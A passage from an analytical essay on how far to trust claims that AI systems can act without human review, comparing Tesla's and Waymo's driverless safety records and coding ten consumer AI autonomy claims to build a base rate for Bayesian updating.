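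By mid-January 2026 the total had reached 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026) concluded from the five new crashes that the cars were getting worse. Whether they were depends on the mileage, which outsiders had to estimate. If the fleet had driven 500,000 miles by the end of November, according to Jacobs's figure, we would expect about five more crashes in the next 300,000 miles at the earlier crash rate, which matches the number that occurred. But if it had already driven 700,000, according to Fortune's figure, we would expect only one or two in the remaining 100,000 miles, and the cars did get worse.

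Nobody outside Tesla can settle this, and the crash reports are heavily redacted. Jalopnik adds that Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as causing only property damage, then changed the report in December to list an injury that required hospital treatment.

Tesla began accumulating driverless miles on 22 January 2026. In July it claimed 380,000 of them with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At Waymo's human benchmark of about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would most likely also have had no serious-injury crashes over that distance. Even over the nearly 2 million miles that Tesla had reached by the end of September, an average driver would most likely have had none, since the expected number is about 0.4.

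Common kinds of crash are more informative than rare ones. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes Tesla's first driverless safety report, which covers 3.1 million miles driven up to 18 October. The cars had no airbag deployments, while Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 over the same distance. If the estimate is right, an average driver would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of having none. This is evidence in Tesla's favour, although the cars mostly keep to slow routes, where airbags deploy less often.

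Tesla's claim of zero injuries, against 9.1 injury crashes expected from human drivers, is harder to interpret. Tesla counts only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, so it leaves out one in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The robotaxi was hardly to blame, but Waymo's figures include crashes of this kind, and Tesla's estimate for human drivers may too.

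Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke the speed limit near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

### Ten years of dates

Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have repeatedly said when the cars would drive themselves.

| When | What Tesla or Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
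| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla didn't make the trip |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | There were none |
| January 2021 | The cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year | Owners still had to supervise |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving would begin in Texas and California in 2025 | Robotaxi customers in Austin rode with a monitor; California still requires a safety driver |
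| 2025 | Robotaxis would reach half of the US population by the end of the year | They served Austin and, with drivers, the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Early 2026 | Seven more markets would open by the end of June | Two of them opened in July; Phoenix and Las Vegas were still "soon" in October |
| April 2026 | Customers would "probably" get unsupervised FSD in the last quarter of 2026 | In October, Tesla moved the date to 2027 |

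Tesla's latest date for launching unsupervised driving in the US is the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) explains that this promise is much smaller than the early ones. Owners may be able to add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi network, but the cars will drive alone only in the zones where that network already operates. In 2016 Tesla said that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. It has since told owners of cars with a later computer, HW3, that their cars can't drive unsupervised.

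### Why one record held and the other slipped

Waymo wasn't much better at forecasting. In 2012, when it was still a Google project, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use its cars within five years, but a driverless service for the public took eight. Waymo's safety claims have held up because they describe what the cars had already done without a driver.

Waymo also added places slowly. It drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, and opened in San Francisco and Los Angeles between those years. Each new city had its own benchmark. Tesla promised a car that could drive itself almost anywhere, so it had no smaller version of that promise to test first. Since January 2026 it has operated more like Waymo, running its own cars in limited zones, and has made more progress towards unsupervised driving than in the previous nine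 years.

Waymo's record is also easier for outsiders to check than Tesla's. Waymo publishes its miles by area and the report number of every crash it counts, so a sceptic can redo the calculation. Tesla now publishes driverless miles by city too, but the redactions in its crash reports make it hard to judge what happened in each crash.

A driverless record in a limited service is not enough by itself to show that a system is accurate enough to act unsupervised. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also tested in a few cities, and each programme shut down after a single terrible crash. Waymo survived, so its record is better than someone should have expected from a typical driverless start-up in 2018.

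Tesla's new date could be the first in the table with adequate evidence behind it when it arrives. Human drivers have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so Tesla needs roughly 15 million driverless miles without one to show that its cars are probably no worse. In late October the cars were adding more than half a million miles a week, a pace that would bring them to 15 million around the end of March 2027. But version 15 will drive many of those miles, so Tesla would also have to show that results from the earlier software still apply to it.

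## Using the record of earlier claims as a starting probability

A base rate from a large set of past claims is a better starting point than one company's record, as long as the choice of cases is fair. Someone who had followed only Waymo would probably believe the next company that says its AI can work alone, while someone who had followed only Tesla probably wouldn't.

### Choosing the cases before looking at the outcomes

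An assessor can easily pick a reference class that gives the answer they want, such as chatbots that gave bad advice if they are sceptical, or products that are still on sale if they are enthusiastic. The remedy is to write the rule for including cases before collecting them, and to leave outcomes out of it.

The rule for the list below is that a company or public body presented an AI system as able to do a job for consumers without a person reviewing each output, and that at least a year has passed since then. Releasing a product that works this way counts as presenting it, even without a slogan. A company that promised only part of a job is judged on that part. Each case then gets one of four codes:

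- *held*, if the system went on doing what the company had described
- *narrowed*, if it does so in fewer places or under tighter conditions
- *human review kept or restored*, if people still do the checking that the AI was supposed to make unnecessary
- *withdrawn*, if the company or public body dropped the system or the claim

The rule excludes some well-known products. OpenAI's browser agent Operator doesn't qualify because, as Shivam notes, it relied on human safeguards for riskier actions. Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah is excluded because it is less than a year old. Air Canada's chatbot gave a famous wrong answer, but a single incident isn't enough to code the case without knowing what the airline had promised about the chatbot and what it did with it afterwards.

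### Ten claims and their outcomes

| Case and year of the claim | What the AI would do | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving, 2016 | Drive the owner's car | Owners still have to supervise | Human review kept |
| Amazon's Just Walk Out, 2016 | Charge shoppers without a checkout | Amazon removed it from its Fresh grocery shops in 2024 | Narrowed |
| Google Duplex, 2018 | Complete most of its phone bookings alone | In 2019, about 64 calls in 100 involved no human caller | Held |
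| IDx-DR, 2018 | Screen for diabetic eye disease with no clinician reading the image | It passed its trial, and clinics use it this way | Held |
| Waymo, 2020 | Drive taxis with nobody at the wheel | 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 | Held |
| McDonald's drive-through, 2021 | Take about 80 per cent of orders | McDonald's ended the test in 2024 | Withdrawn |
| DoNotPay's "robot lawyer", by 2021 | Replace a human lawyer | A regulator barred the claim unless the company has evidence | Withdrawn |
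| New York City's business chatbot, 2023 | Answer questions about city rules | The city took it down in 2026 | Withdrawn |
| Klarna's customer-service assistant, 2024 | Handle two-thirds of chats | It still handled two-thirds in 2025 | Held |
| Apple's news summaries, 2024 | Condense news alerts | Apple suspended them in 2025, then brought them back with a warning | Narrowed |

The McDonald's case is unusual because the company had a minimum accuracy for its ordering system. In 2021 its chief executive said that the system was about 85 per cent accurate at ten Chicago restaurants and that staff had to take only a fifth of orders, according to NBC Bay Area. Nation's Restaurant News reports that McDonald's wanted more than 95 per cent before adopting it widely, and that an analyst's report in 2022 put accuracy in the low 80s. The company then removed the system from more than 100 restaurants.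 These accuracy figures are much better evidence that the system wasn't ready than customers' videos of its best-remembered errors, such as nine sweet teas on one order.

Just Walk Out used cameras and sensors to work out what each shopper had taken. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by The Information that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, compared with a target of 20 to 50. Amazon told Retail Dive that it was inaccurate to say the technology relied on human reviewers, because these employees' "primary role" was to label video for training. Both accounts could be true, since the employees could also have reviewed sales. Amazon said that the share of sales needing review had fallen since 2022. *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024) reports the system's removal from Amazon's Fresh shops. By then, cost may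 have mattered as much as accuracy, since the cameras were hard to install in existing shops and sometimes required extensive remodelling.

New York City promised business owners that its chatbot would give them "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, according to THE CITY (2024). When reporters tested the chatbot, it said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal there. The city added warnings and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would answer. A new mayor called it "functionally unusable" and closed it (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

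According to the FTC, DoNotPay didn't test whether its service performed at the level of a human lawyer, and didn't hire lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The case therefore provides no evidence about how good the software was. The final order requires the company to pay $193,000.

One of Apple's summaries, displayed as a BBC alert, falsely said that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself, as 9to5Mac recounts. Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). They returned later that year for users who choose them, with a warning in red that ends "Verify information". The summaries still appear without anyone approving them, so the warning doesn't count as a review and the code is "narrowed".

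### Did Klarna's claim hold?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the hardest case to classify, and both sides of the AI debate cite it. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page promoting a customer's results, reports that in its first month Klarna's AI assistant handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, did the work of 700 full-time agents, and satisfied customers as much as human agents did.

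In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". It was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). Many news outlets took this as an admission that the AI project had failed. A week later, in an interview with Kantrowitz (*Klarna CEO*, 2025), Siemiatkowski said they were wrong. He said that Klarna's AI assistant was doing more than before and that the new employees were for complicated conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced. By November the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people and had saved $60 million, according to *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (Observer, 2025).

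The claim held on the company's original terms, since the assistant was still handling two-thirds of chats more than a year later. But all of these figures come from Klarna, and none is an error rate. Some may also be old. The company told Kantrowitz that the assistant had cut repeat inquiries by 25 per cent and resolved chats in two minutes instead of eleven, the same figures OpenAI's page gives for the first month.

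Equal satisfaction scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Gergely Orosz, an engineer who tried the assistant, found that it quoted the help pages accurately and quickly passed him on to a person. If it keeps the easy questions and passes disputes on to people, it should get higher ratings than those people. An equal score could mean that it would do worse than they would on the same questions.

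### Counting the outcomes

Of the ten claims in the table, four held, two narrowed, one still needs human review and three ended in withdrawal. The share that held is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 74 per cent. This interval would be right if the cases were independent and drawn at random from all such claims. These are well-known cases, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The estimate depends about as much on how the claims are coded as on chance. Klarna and Duplex count as successes only because each company claimed that AI could do part of a job. If the question is how often AI replaces people altogether, both are failures, which leaves two successes in ten (interval 3 to 56 per cent). But Apple has brought its summaries back, and Amazon scaled back Just Walk Out without abandoning it. If both of those count as successes along with the original four, six of the ten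 claims held (26 to 88 per cent).

The result also depends on when somebody checks the claim. Someone checking the New York chatbot in the summer of 2024 would have classed it as "narrowed". Siemiatkowski put himself in "the Elon Musk box" of people who say that everything will happen in three months when it will probably take three years. The base rate for claims like that could be low after one year and high after ten. A consumer deciding whether to stop checking an assistant today needs the one-year rate.

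### Failures make news, and successes stop being called AI

A list drawn from news coverage will contain too many failures, because people don't post videos of correctly taken orders. The second bias is that people stop thinking of an AI system as AI once it works. Spam filters control which messages people see, and card companies' software declines suspicious payments within seconds, both without a person approving the decision. Millions of people read foreign websites through machine translation that no translator has checked. None of these systems is in the table, partly because they spread gradually, with no single launch claim to judge them by.

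Counting all three as successes raises the total from four out of 10 to seven out of 13, or 54 per cent (25 to 81). So three forgotten cases are enough to turn a minority of successes into a majority, and surely more than three have been forgotten.

Users of these successful products also correct many of the errors themselves, and their corrections show the maker how often the system is wrong. They can retrieve a wrongly filtered email from the spam folder, and a cardholder whose payment is declined can usually try again or ring the bank. Machine translation has been good enough for menus and news articles, but people still pay translators for contracts. The higher base rate is therefore a fair starting point for an assistant that sorts email, but much less so for one that commits its owner to a non-refundable $30,000 fee.

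The record is also biased in the other direction, because a company that quietly drops a pilot makes no news, while vendors advertise their customers' successes, as OpenAI did with Klarna. An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives is less exposed to these problems because it asked about AI projects in general. According to Ivanova, only one project in four delivered the return it had promised, and 16 per cent spread across the whole company. The survey measured financial return rather than accuracy, and an accurate system can still lose money. Still, it suggests that the table's low share isn't entirely due to reporters looking for embarrassing stories.

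A better list would start from launches instead of outcomes. Someone could take every consumer AI product announced at one large trade fair in 2023, including the dull ones, and find out what each does today. Until someone does this, one in three is a reasonable starting probability for a new claim. It lies between the strict count of 20 per cent and the 54 per cent that includes the quiet successes, and could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points either way.

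### Whether old failures still count

At least six of the ten claims predate ChatGPT, and none of the systems launched with a model comparable to those of late 2026. The software tasks that AI can complete have grown from about an hour long in early 2025 to roughly a working week. In 2024, a chatbot could not correctly give New York's minimum wage. That failure is weak evidence about a current model that can look the figure up, so it should not count at full weight.

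But better models don't remove every cause of failure. Apple's summary system, for example, gets only the text of a notification, which is already short, so a more capable model would write smoother summaries of the same inadequate text. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* describes an early test of the restored feature in which the summaries were true but made little sense. According to the article, the software would need to open the app or follow the link to do better, and Apple had no plans to allow either.

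DoNotPay's claim would have been untested even if the company had used the best model in the world. Siemiatkowski said Klarna's quality problem came from giving too much weight to cost, and a cheaper and better model makes it more tempting to do that. Better models don't improve accountability either, because a business owner who follows a city chatbot's illegal advice still pays the fine, even if the chatbot gives such advice less often.

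Drive-through ordering allows a rough check, because several chains have tried again with newer technology. In June 2026 McDonald's announced its second attempt, ArchIQ, which uses Google's technology and began with tests at five American restaurants. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* cites a franchisee's post on X saying that about 90 per cent of more than a million orders needed no employee. The figure was 80 per cent in 2021, so the share of orders needing an employee has apparently halved in five years.

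That is real progress if the figures are right, but it is slower than the progress on benchmarks. The source is also weak. Five restaurants taking 1,000 drive-through orders a day each would need 200 days to reach a million, so the total probably includes earlier tests or other sites. And an order that no employee touched isn't necessarily correct, since the customer may not notice a missing item until they get home.

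Taco Bell has also changed its mind. In August 2025 it was publicly rethinking where to use voice AI. McGraw Hill's summary of the news, *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), concluded that only people could do the job for the moment. By June 2026 the system was running in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. Anyone who had coded the case as a failure in 2025 would have been wrong.

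Employees still intervene often at some chains, though. In tests by mystery shoppers, they stepped in on 30 per cent of orders at Taco Bell and 33 per cent at Wendy's, but only 3 per cent at Bojangles, which uses a system from Hi Auto. These figures appear in The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*, which is noticeably favourable to Hi Auto. Even so, a tenfold gap between chains in the same year is much larger than McDonald's improvement over five years. If the gap is even roughly right, the vendor, the menu and how staff are told to intervene matter more than the model's release year.

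A chain may also drop an accurate system because its customers dislike it. *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research firm Metrigy found about 80 per cent of consumers preferred a human order taker. About 22 per cent said they preferred dealing with AI agents, while businesses believed the share was about 40 per cent. Preference for AI did rise by more than four percentage points in one quarter of 2026.

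The later attempts suggest giving old failures less weight. How much less should depend on the cause. A newer model may well have fixed a failure caused by mishearing or by a gap in the system's knowledge. But an old failure counts nearly as much as a new one if the system didn't have access to the information it needed, or if nobody tested it.

### From a starting probability to a decision

Evidence about the product in question should then move the starting probability up or down. The simplest way to calculate this uses odds. A probability of one in three is the same as odds of 1 to 2, meaning one chance that the claim is true for every two that it is false. Then

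new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio,

where

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose the maker of the bill-paying assistant says that it is accurate enough to pay bills alone, and reports that its new model scores higher on a benchmark. A maker with a safe product would report such a gain perhaps 90 per cent of the time. A maker with an unsafe product would report one perhaps 60 per cent of the time, because almost every new model beats the last one on something. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds that the product is safe from 1:2 to 1.5:2, or from a probability of 33 per cent to 43 per cent.

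Now suppose that an independent auditor publishes good field data. If such a result is 60 per cent likely for a safe product and 10 per cent likely for an unsafe one, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 2, or 75 per cent. (All these percentages are invented to show the method.)

People who disagree about the base rate will still disagree after a benchmark gain, but less after an audit:

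| Starting probability | After weak evidence (ratio 1.5) | After strong evidence (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the strict count) | 27% | 60% |
| 33% | 43% | 75% |
| 54% (with the quiet successes) | 64% | 88% |

Evidence is strong in this sense when we would be surprised to see it if the claim were false. Even a small amount of unimpressive evidence can be strong. An impressive video of an agent booking a whole holiday without a mistake is weak evidence, because a maker whose agent fails half the time can keep filming until it succeeds.

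For a well-designed audit, the likelihood ratio can be calculated instead of guessed. For example, the staged-release test allows at most four harmful errors in 5,000 payments. An assistant that makes one harmful error per 2,500 payments passes about 95 per cent of the time. One that makes a harmful error per 540 payments, the highest tolerable rate for a $300 loss, passes about 5 per cent of the time. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20, which would raise the starting odds of 1 to 2 to a probability of about 91 per cent.

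In practice the ratio is lower, because an unsafe product has other ways to pass. The auditor may overlook errors, or the maker may update the model after the test. Using a ratio of 6 instead of 20 roughly allows for these problems. If the maker could rerun the test until the product passed, the ratio would fall close to 1 and passing would provide almost no evidence of safety.

Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of weak evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent. Three independent benchmark gains with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and a probability of 63 per cent. If all three benchmarks reward the same improvement in web browsing, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the right figure is probably nearer 43 per cent.

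The lack of a published audit can also be evidence against a claim. A company whose assistant has taken a billion actions could audit a sample of them for very little money. Suppose 60 per cent of makers with a safe product would publish such an audit, but only 20 per cent of makers with an unsafe one. Then finding no audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 33 to 20 per cent. This reduction is unfair for a product that came out last week, but much fairer for one that has been on sale for a year, because its maker has had the records all along.
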